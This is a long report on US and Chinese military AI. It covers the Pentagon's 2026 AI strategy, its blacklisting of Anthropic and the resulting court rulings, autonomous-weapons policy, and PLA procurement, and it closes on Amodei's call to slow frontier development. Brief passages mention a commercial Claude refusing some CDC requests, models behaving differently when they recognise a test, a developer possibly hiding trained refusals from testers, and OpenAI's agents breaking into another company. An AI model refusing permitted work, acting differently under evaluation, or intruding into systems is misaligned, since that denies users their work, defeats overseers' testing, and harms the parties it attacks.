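The Department of War tried to cut Anthropic off from the US military three and a half months before the Commerce Department ended foreigners' access to the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without a person's decision. The department wanted contracts that allowed any lawful use. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had made that demand standard for every AI supplier in a strategy memo he signed on January 9, 2026.

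### The January strategy

In the memo, which the Department of War (2026) announced three days later, Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" fighting force and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend. Hegseth estimated neither risk and applied the same ranking to every use. The strategy covers both software that drafts travel forms and software that helps choose targets. The ranking is defensible for travel forms, where a mistake wastes an hour of somebody's time, but much harder to defend for choosing targets.

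Seven "pace-setting projects" lead the programme. Agent Network will develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting, and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth describes Project Grant only as a more dynamic form of deterrence. The remaining two, GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents, bring AI tools to the department's staff. Each project has a single leader who reports progress every month, and each had until July 9 to give its first users a demonstration.

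Other deadlines in the memo were just as short:

| Time allowed | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 7 days | Officials who refuse the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal |
| 30 days | Each service and command names at least three more AI projects to speed up |
| 30 days after a model's public release | The military has the new model in use |
| 60 days | Each part of the department submits a plan for hiring AI staff |
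| 90 days | The AI office sets tests of "model objectivity" for choosing suppliers |
| 180 days | Every contract for AI services contains "any lawful use" language |

The 30-day rule for new models leaves military testers about a month to find out how a model behaves. Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute, and he listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers". The six-page strategy, which does not mention ethics, is the Pentagon's third AI-acceleration strategy in four years, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

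The "any lawful use" clause appears under a heading that dismisses "utopian idealism". Hegseth told the department to use models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. AI companies normally publish these policies to forbid uses such as fraud or weapons design. Under the new clause, the company gives up the right to set its own limits on military use and relies on the law instead.

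### What the military already uses

The department launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 to give generative AI to its 3 million military and civilian staff, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The number who use it may be far lower. Defense Mirror's *U.S. War Department Launches Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy* lists Google and xAI among the suppliers. Hegseth's memo classes the platform as an office project, separate from the combat projects.

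Targeting and planning tools are older. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and suggests possible targets for people to approve.

Claude had a longer record in classified work than its rivals. The most reliable account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), since both sides agreed on most of its facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, through Anthropic's partners. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Outside the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic had heard only praise for Claude from its government customers.

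The role of these tools in the operations of 2026 is less clear. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict and said that people made the final decisions. This is good evidence that the military used AI but weak evidence about human control, since a person's final decision can be a formality.

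There is less evidence about Venezuela. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, which the government's papers do not name. *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), from the conservative site RedState, reports that Anthropic gave the court press articles identifying the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Claude's use in a military operation is therefore officially acknowledged, but the link to Venezuela rests on press reports. The court record also does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's abilities, the law or something else. The executive raised the matter with a software vendor, and Michael identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use. Dario Amodei told the department before the designation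 that the company had no objection.

### From a contract clause to a blacklist

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic's terms for the military already permitted foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, which had been in its military contracts from the start. Michael and Amodei politely exchanged drafts by email from December to early March.

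On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard the case in California, pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because the first treats the company as a danger and the second as essential to national security.

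Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on civilian work. Eight agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security, issued orders to end their use of Anthropic's products. On March 4, a day after Hegseth signed the formal papers, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

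Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, along with a "safety layer" that Amodei called "safety theater" in an internal memo later leaked to the press. Google and xAI were already supplying GenAI.mil. Hegseth's 180-day deadline passed in July, so new AI contracts with the department should now include the "any lawful use" clause. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

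The government also kept working with Anthropic after labelling it a risk. In April the National Security Agency reportedly began using Mythos. The Treasury, which had announced in March that it was dropping Claude, was soon leading much of the government's response to Mythos. Officials were still working out how to adopt the model when government lawyers defended the designation in court in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

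### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws against Anthropic, so on March 9 the company sued in two courts.

The California case concerned a 2010 procurement law on the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled against most of them on August 27. She read the law as dealing with covert acts, and did not consider a supplier that argues openly over contract terms to be an adversary. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The official reasoning consisted of one four-page memo that Michael wrote while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with the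 company.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the second case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. That act covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product, add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation, weighing one company's financial losses against court interference in military buying "during an active military conflict". On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

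Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse certain tasks. He accepted that the company's intentions were "noble" but found them irrelevant because the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode. The department had not given the notice the act requires before an exclusion, which the majority called a harmless error. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Anthropic did not fit the act's definition.

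Both rulings stand for now. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the department can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it, but the California injunction still blocks the broader designation. Contractors have to remove Claude only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

The different wording of the two laws explains why the courts disagreed about what a supply-chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about motive. From the same underlying facts, Lin found that Anthropic's public speech was a main reason for the punishment, while the appeals majority concluded that the exclusion followed from the company's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with its advocacy. Lin has the better evidence on the February announcements, in which Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious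 rhetoric" and barred business unrelated to the military. The majority has a point about the exclusion from military systems, because Hegseth had demanded "any lawful use" from all suppliers in January, before Amodei's public refusal.

The majority's reading of "manipulate" could apply well beyond Anthropic, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. According to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*, the company made this argument on October 13, when it asked the full court to rehear the case. It said the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". The act also required Hegseth to find that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, according to National Law Review's *D.C.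 Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. But if courts defer to the secretary on those findings as well, these requirements will give suppliers little protection.

On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

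### The government's case

The government's argument runs in four steps:

1. Elected leaders and their commanders decide how the United States fights, within the law.
2. Anthropic's two limits are stricter than the law, so accepting them would let a company forbid a lawful operation.
3. AI models are black boxes, and a supplier that objects to the military's work could train those objections into its next version without anyone noticing.
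4. Troops cannot depend on such a supplier in combat, and neither can contractors that build on its model.

Amodei accepted the first step in public, writing that the department, and not private companies, makes military decisions.

The complaint about a company veto is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case. Michael said that in a December meeting Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. That arrangement would be unworkable for missile defence. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That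 uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin agreed the department was free to do.

There is much less evidence for the fear of sabotage. Neither side disputes that Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, or change a model or shut it down once the department has it. The department and its contractors test each new version before they use it. On March 17 Michael told the court that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. In his next statement, a week later, he dropped that claim and warned about updates instead. The government's one real example of trained refusals getting in the way dates from 2025, when a commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. A determined developer might be able to hide a refusal from testers, since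 some models already behave differently when they recognise a test. But every supplier's models carry that risk, as the government conceded when it called Claude no riskier than any other "black box".

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's argument has five steps:

1. Claude is not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and a mistake could kill the wrong people.
2. Congress wrote the surveillance laws before AI could gather and combine information about Americans on a huge scale, so a use can be lawful and still be an abuse.
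3. The company that trains and tests a model knows best how it fails.
4. A supplier may set its terms, and a customer that dislikes them may leave. Anthropic offered to help the department switch.
5. Punishing the company across the whole government was therefore retaliation for its views.

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons will weaken as models improve, because it is based on what Claude can do reliably today. Its objection to mass surveillance would remain, because more capable models would make such surveillance easier. Amodei had written in January that democracies need a hard line against such uses.

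Anthropic's claim to know its models best is only partly right. It has studied how Claude fails in general, but it cannot see how the military uses Claude, and the Pentagon runs its own evaluations.

In February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, Anthropic's two limits would have restricted the military little. The department objected to letting a company put them in a contract, because the contract would bind it even if a later secretary changed the policy, and Anthropic wanted them in writing for much the same reason. Parnell's remark that mass surveillance is illegal does not address Anthropic's concern, which was about surveillance that the law does not yet forbid.

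*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* is a commentary from the National Defense University, the Pentagon's college for senior officers. In it, Annett and Giordano argue that the plan to put xAI's Grok on the department's classified and unclassified networks changes who holds decision-making authority. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" gives up its contractual limits, but its training choices still shape what the model tells an officer.

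### Directive 3000.09 and the meaning of "lawful"

"Any lawful use" protects people from autonomous weapons only if a law restricts those weapons, and no US statute bans them. The main restraint is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2023 policy on autonomous weapons.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either, and it does not require a person to approve each strike. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which can vary with the weapon and the situation. Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or get new instructions. Senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal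 development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems that a person supervises are exempt from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for urgent military need.

Hegseth's January memo did not change the directive, but in it he told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Because the directive is not a statute, the Barrier Removal Board could, on the memo's wording, waive parts of it for a particular project. Hegseth can also rewrite it, though a defence law of December 2023 requires him to tell the armed services committees within 30 days. A supplier that has signed an "any lawful use" contract is therefore relying on a limit that its customer can change. It is also unclear whether breaking a department policy would make a use unlawful under the contract.

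Congress could make the limits harder to change. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced two bills on military AI in June 2026, though Trump could veto either one.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30 Hegseth told several hundred junior officers and enlisted troops at Quantico, Virginia, that he would create an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would be the country's 12th combatant command (Peniston, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, 2026) and the first new one since Space Command in 2019 (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Hegseth credited "superintelligence", among other things, with making cheap precision weapons possible. Trump had signed his order renaming AI the day before, and Hegseth was almost certainly using the new label, since the drones he had in mind don't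 need anything close to superhuman AI.

The new command is meant to build drones and other robotic systems and get them to the whole force faster. In the US military, the Army, Navy and other services recruit, train and buy equipment, while combatant commands direct the fighting. Hegseth wants this command to have "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, so that the people who buy drones work directly with those who use them. He took the idea from Ukraine, where cheap drones account for an estimated 70% of Russian casualties. He said the lesson of the war was to value a system built to adapt quickly over any one type of drone.

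The command will not exist for about a year. Until then, a preparatory effort called Project Agincourt will test ways to bring operators and entrepreneurs together. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reported in October that each military service will also set up its own component of the command. The plan has grown since April, when Hegseth told Congress he would create a "sub-unified" command beneath an existing combatant command. That same month, Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up a separate body with a similar name, the Autonomous Warfare Command (U.S. Southern Command, *SOUTHCOM establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

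The Pentagon's 2027 budget request to Congress includes about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The requested total for all drone and counter-drone items is nearly $74 billion.

The budget does not show how many of these weapons will choose their own targets. Many drones need an operator throughout or only follow a target a person has picked. But jamming can cut the link between a drone and its operator, which gives every army at war a reason to let drones finish an attack alone. A command with its own buying power and a mandate for speed will feel that pressure more than most. It will need the senior review or a waiver for each such weapon the directive does not exempt.

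## How the Chinese military is adopting AI

The PLA wants much of what Hegseth ordered in January, including drone swarms and software that helps officers plan battles faster. But China has not published a comparable order with named projects and deadlines, so foreign analysts rely on the PLA's procurement notices, its newspaper, its researchers' papers and US government reports. These sources are much better evidence of what the PLA wants and buys than of what works.

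### Intelligentized warfare and the PLA's goals

Chinese leaders describe military modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization gives the forces modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatization connects them through networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI. Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes command, sensing and weapons. The State Council's 2017 AI plan called for AI to support "command and decision-making, military deduction [war games], defense equipment".

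The PLA's interest in AI follows from how it expects to win. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, explain that its doctrine is to paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command posts that hold its forces together. To find those weak points in time, the PLA must combine far more data from satellites, ships, drones and intercepted signals than staff officers can read. If software sorts the data, a commander can act before the enemy has moved or hidden.

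Inexperience is another motive, since the PLA last fought a major war in 1979, against Vietnam. The Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI, 2025) argues that the PLA uses AI war games and predictive models as a substitute for combat experience. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA sees decision-support software as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

China's official aim for 2027, the PLA's centenary, is to speed up all three stages of military modernisation together, and it wants a "world-class" military by 2049. The US Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2025) interprets the 2027 goal more specifically, concluding that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of that year. Unlike China's civilian AI Plus plan, the published military goals have no percentage targets for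 AI adoption, so outsiders cannot measure progress against them.

### What the PLA asks for and buys

Probasco and colleagues at CSET collected more than 9,000 notices from 2023 and 2024 in which the PLA invited bids for AI-related goods and services. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to select the notices from a larger set, then translated them with the model. They also read a large subset themselves and consulted the Chinese originals.

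One notice was for a system to control more than 80 airborne craft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location. Many concerned the sea, particularly using sonar data to find submarines. The US Navy has an advantage in this area that would matter in a war over Taiwan. The PLA also wanted a searchable library for making deepfakes in at least ten languages, and a platform to simulate how influence campaigns spread through social networks.

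American doctrine divides targeting into six steps, from finding a target to assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's procurement notices for targeting covered finding, identifying and tracking targets, and a few covered damage assessment. The notices are poor evidence of whether the PLA would let a machine decide when to fire, because they exclude classified purchases and the researchers found no major weapons systems among them.

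The figure of 9,000 is easy to misread because the researchers counted a notice as AI-related if it involved data collection or equipment that might use AI. One base-security order was for more than 1,000 cameras. The researchers did not count notices by task because many were too vague. The notices are no longer online and the researchers do not cite them individually, so other scholars cannot easily check how they interpreted them.

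Most of the budgets were small, and many suppliers had only three to six months to deliver. The researchers take this as a sign that the military is experimenting widely and expects little from any one project. Hegseth gave his pace-setting projects about the same amount of time to produce a first demonstration. Suppliers can build a prototype in six months, but seldom a system that a whole navy can depend on.

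Contract awards are firmer evidence, because the PLA has at least chosen a supplier. CSET studied 2,857 award notices from the same two years and found that only 338 of the 1,560 winners received more than one contract, which is consistent with a military trying many things. The awards still do not show whether suppliers delivered, or whether any unit kept using what it received.

### Commercial language models in PLA notices

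In more recent notices, the Chinese military asks for Chinese commercial models by name. The examples below come from McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* and from a 2026 joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China, as described in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

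| Date | Models named | What the PLA wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model to adapt and run on a military office network |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A cyber training range in Anhui province |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and image comparison |
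| January 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Help with writing software and agents, on a network without internet access |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |

Much of this is office work that any large organisation might give to a chatbot. The cyber range is more worrying because the buyer wanted it to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The House committees cite a notice dated July 10 that contains the same two phrases and may be for a later stage of the same project. Cyber ranges are used for practice, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

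Both sets of examples come from people arguing for a position. McFaul and Bresnick published theirs just before a House committee took up bills on chip controls, and the other set comes from House committees that want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work. The notices are real, but the ones selected may not be typical. Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and a few examples for the whole landscape, and a list of tenders makes both mistakes easy.

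### From a secrecy problem to an in-house model

Research papers sometimes describe a system that somebody has built. NDTV's *Chinese Researchers Used OpenAI, Anthropic Models To Train Domestic AI*, a Reuters investigation from July 2026, covers more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases with military links.

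In one paper, researchers from Unit 96941, a PLA intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, wanted a language model to help with military source code. They considered outside companies' models unsuitable for classified information, so they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code and trained a Chinese model on those summaries. They reported that the new model could run entirely inside Chinese military networks, with no further need to send code to an outside company.

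This small-scale distillation probably produced a fairly modest tool, since GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and much stronger models were available when the paper came out in 2025. Reuters describes the code as sensitive, but the method protects secrets only if the code sent to OpenAI was harmless. The paper is evidence that the unit wanted such a model and had the skill to build it, but it does not show that the unit's programmers use it.

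Some of the other cases show no sign of American models. Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model to fit on a drone, so the drone could keep analysing video when its communications failed. Distillation is a standard technique, and any country with drones would want this capability. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences did something similar with target recognition for drones, ships and unmanned submarines, but tested it only in a simulated operation.

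### The parade and the Pentagon's report

In September 2025 the PLA paraded unmanned ground vehicles, aerial and underwater drones, and autonomous combat aircraft meant to fly beside piloted jets, according to The Decoder. The parade showed that China's leaders want foreign governments to see these machines, but spectators could not tell how much the machines can do without an operator or whether they can work together when an enemy is jamming them.

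The latest Pentagon report on the PLA, released on December 23, 2025, mostly covers 2024. It finds that China is still accelerating its development of military AI. According to DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025), the Pentagon also judges that China has been catching up in generative AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports the Pentagon's finding that smugglers have probably supplied DeepSeek and Huawei with American chips for projects of potential military use.

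The department can draw on intelligence that outside researchers never see, which is a reason to take the report seriously. But the public cannot check that intelligence, and a military that is asking Congress for money benefits from making its rival look formidable. The report may also be biased in the other direction. Its preface praises Trump for relations with China "stronger than they have been in many years", so the department also had reasons not to sound too alarmed.

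### Suppliers, and whether one could refuse

Military-civil fusion is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and research into defence work. The PLA needs it for AI because China's state defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology. The PLA may advertise sensitive projects openly so that commercial companies can bid on them. Units have asked for DJI drones, Unitree robot dogs and algorithms from iFlytek, a speech-recognition company.

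CSET found that state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing PLA ties still won the most AI contracts, and that eleven of the top fifteen winners came from the state and defence sector. An earlier CSET comparison, from the time of the Covid pandemic, found that universities won 14% of Chinese military AI contracts and 3% of American ones. The Chinese sample had only 119 contracts, so the exact share is uncertain.

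Many procurement notices exclude companies less than three years old, a rule that would have kept DeepSeek, founded in 2023, from bidding for much of this work. The PLA has still used DeepSeek's models, because an older company can win the contract, download the weights and install them.

The main difference from the American arrangement is that the PLA can use models with public weights. The Pentagon gets Claude or Gemini under agreements with developers that keep their weights private, so Anthropic could put limits in a contract and then refuse to remove them. A PLA unit can run a DeepSeek model without any agreement with DeepSeek. Airbnb likewise told the House committees that it runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States without any commercial deal with a Chinese developer. So a PLA tender that names DeepSeek is not evidence that DeepSeek agreed to help.

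The House committees reported that people associated with the cyber-intelligence bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force had visited the Beijing headquarters of the AI developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the two, but did not report what the visitors discussed.

The question of refusal will matter more if Chinese companies stop giving away their best models. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of theirs. These changes followed an October proposal from China's Commerce Ministry to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military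 targets. A PLA unit that wanted the full version of such a model would need the developer's help.

A Chinese company can quietly decline PLA work by not bidding, but openly refusing a direct request would be much harder. The 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and no leading Chinese AI developer is known to have publicly refused the PLA or taken it to court. American companies come under pressure too, as when Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But Anthropic could criticise the government in public and sue it, and it won one of its two cases. No Chinese company could expect an independent court to hear such a case against the Party's army.

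### Doubts inside the PLA

The PLA's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, which the Central Military Commission controls, gives the best view of the PLA's own doubts about AI. Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, ran a keyword search of more than 145,000 articles the newspaper published from January 2018 to June 2026. In *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026), Lim reports that the number of articles reserving the final decision in AI-enabled operations for a human commander rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025.

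That increase looks less dramatic because the newspaper's other coverage of AI also grew. Articles that mention AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, and those linking AI to command roughly tripled. Insistence on human commanders has therefore grown only slightly faster than enthusiasm for AI. But that insistence has lasted through the whole boom, which suggests a settled official position. The writers usually argue that only a person can bear responsibility for war. They accept that commanders may give machines limited autonomy, as long as the commanders can still intervene.

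Articles that defend human command on operational grounds outnumber those that defend it on grounds of Party control by more than 20 to one. Lim cautions against reading too much into this, because the Party commands the army and the two are hard to separate. Officers who say that software cannot replace a commander may also be protecting their own standing. The newspaper prints only what the leadership permits, so its articles cannot show what officers think in private, or how much a busy commander checks before accepting a machine's suggestion.

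Bad data is a more practical worry. Lim counted about 340 articles on the quality of AI training data. In one, the writer warned that a model with skewed training data might direct fire at secondary targets. Data fabrication came up six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. At the end of 2025, the Central Military Commission issued disciplinary rules against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows that units invent results.

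The purges could make this worse. An officer who has watched superiors disappear has a strong reason to report that everything is ready. Software trained on those reports would give commanders the same false picture and make it look more authoritative. Lim found no article that made this connection, though an editor could hardly have printed one that blamed Xi's own campaign. The effect is plausible, but no outsider has shown that it has degraded a particular PLA system.

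On January 24, 2026, the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, who ran the joint staff. That left only one of the six generals Xi appointed to the commission in 2022, a specialist in discipline rather than operations. CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* finds that the purges reach far below the commission into the whole leadership of the PLA. In August, Lim cited an estimate that barely a fifth of key posts had permanent holders.

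PLA buyers are also wary of systems they do not control. Unit 96941 would not trust another company's model with secrets, and the May 2026 notice required all four model families to work without an internet connection. Many notices require Chinese technology.

The PLA keeps requesting American chips, although Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued that it "simply can't rely" on them. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, but they cannot say how many chips the PLA received. In July 2024, for instance, a unit requested 10 million core hours on a supercomputer with Nvidia chips.

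One argument for chip controls is that they would slow the PLA, because it uses commercial models trained on American chips. This is probably right for hacking, where a few months' progress can make a large difference. It is less convincing for most of the uses in the notices. The laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s planned to run mid-sized DeepSeek and Qwen models, which were much weaker than the strongest Chinese models of the time, and a year-old model is good enough for translating documents. Newer chips also won't help much if a unit's main problem is bad data.

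### Are the obstacles serious?

Analysts who emphasise the purges tend to be pessimistic about the PLA's near future. China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, judges that Xi probably wanted to clean up corrupt parts of the military to get it ready for 2027, but the scale of the purges has probably delayed those preparations. Lim expects AI to disappoint Xi as long as honest reporting remains dangerous.

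Others see obstacles that the PLA is overcoming or working around. Erickson's *Latest Pentagon Report* (2026) summarises the Pentagon's view that the PLA is making progress even as it faces disruption. Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that the PLA's AI drive was further along than most observers assumed. Joel Wuthnow, whose argument Lim discusses, thinks the disruption is temporary. He worries more about the late 2020s, when new commanders may have better credentials but less standing to restrain Xi.

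The two camps are partly describing different things, since the evidence suggests that the PLA is buying prototypes quickly while its high command is in disarray. The purges matter most for software that depends on what officers report, such as tools that assess readiness or plan supplies, and much less, as Lim acknowledges, for software that learns from cameras and sonar. The PLA could therefore make good progress on finding American ships while its command software remains unreliable, and ship-finding may be the more urgent danger in a war over Taiwan.

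### What the two militaries do with language models

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday work | GenAI.mil, open to 3 million staff since December 2025 | Notices for models on office networks since October 2024; number of users unknown |
| Intelligence and planning | Claude in use by intelligence and defence agencies since 2024 | Notices for translation, flight-path analysis and a command system |
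| Hacking | The NSA reportedly uses Mythos | Notices for a cyber training range with DeepSeek |
| Use in a real operation | Officially acknowledged for Claude | None confirmed |
| How the military gets models | Mostly agreements with developers of closed models | Open-weight models installed by contractors, and some in-house models |
| Main public evidence | Court records and officials' statements | Purchase notices and research papers |

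On this evidence, the American military is ahead in actual use of AI. Its agencies were already using Claude in 2024, when the PLA made its first known request for a commercial language model, for an office network.

But the public record is less complete for China than for the US. Americans know about their military's use of Claude partly because the Pentagon and Anthropic had a dispute in which both had to give evidence in court. The US military also went to war in 2026, and reporters asked what software it was using. China had neither a lawsuit nor a war, so a similar amount of Chinese military use could have gone unreported.

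The two militaries may be closer in their access to good models than the gap between their companies suggests. The Pentagon has cut itself off from Claude. A PLA unit can download any open-weight model on the day it is released, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which the House committees describe as comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyber exploits. The committees also say that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing. How much each military benefits from its models then depends on the data it gives them and on whether officers check the answers.

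Several of the Chinese notices were for software that would read news and social media from around the world, predict political events and suggest responses. Probasco and colleagues warn that if Chinese leaders come to rely on such tools, American officials will find it harder to predict how Beijing will interpret their signals in a crisis. They doubt that the two governments would sign a binding agreement on decision-support software, but think that talks could lead to shared minimum technical standards.

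## The September 2026 call to slow frontier development

The US and Chinese militaries get their language models from a small group of commercial developers. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, one of these developers, asked the whole industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Within days, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind voiced support, Trump blamed a "SICK conspiracy", and China's state press described the essay as a plan to contain China.

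Earlier in 2026, Amodei had called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would keep going. In September he gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because models now help build their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company.

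Amodei still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. Models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways researchers can study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

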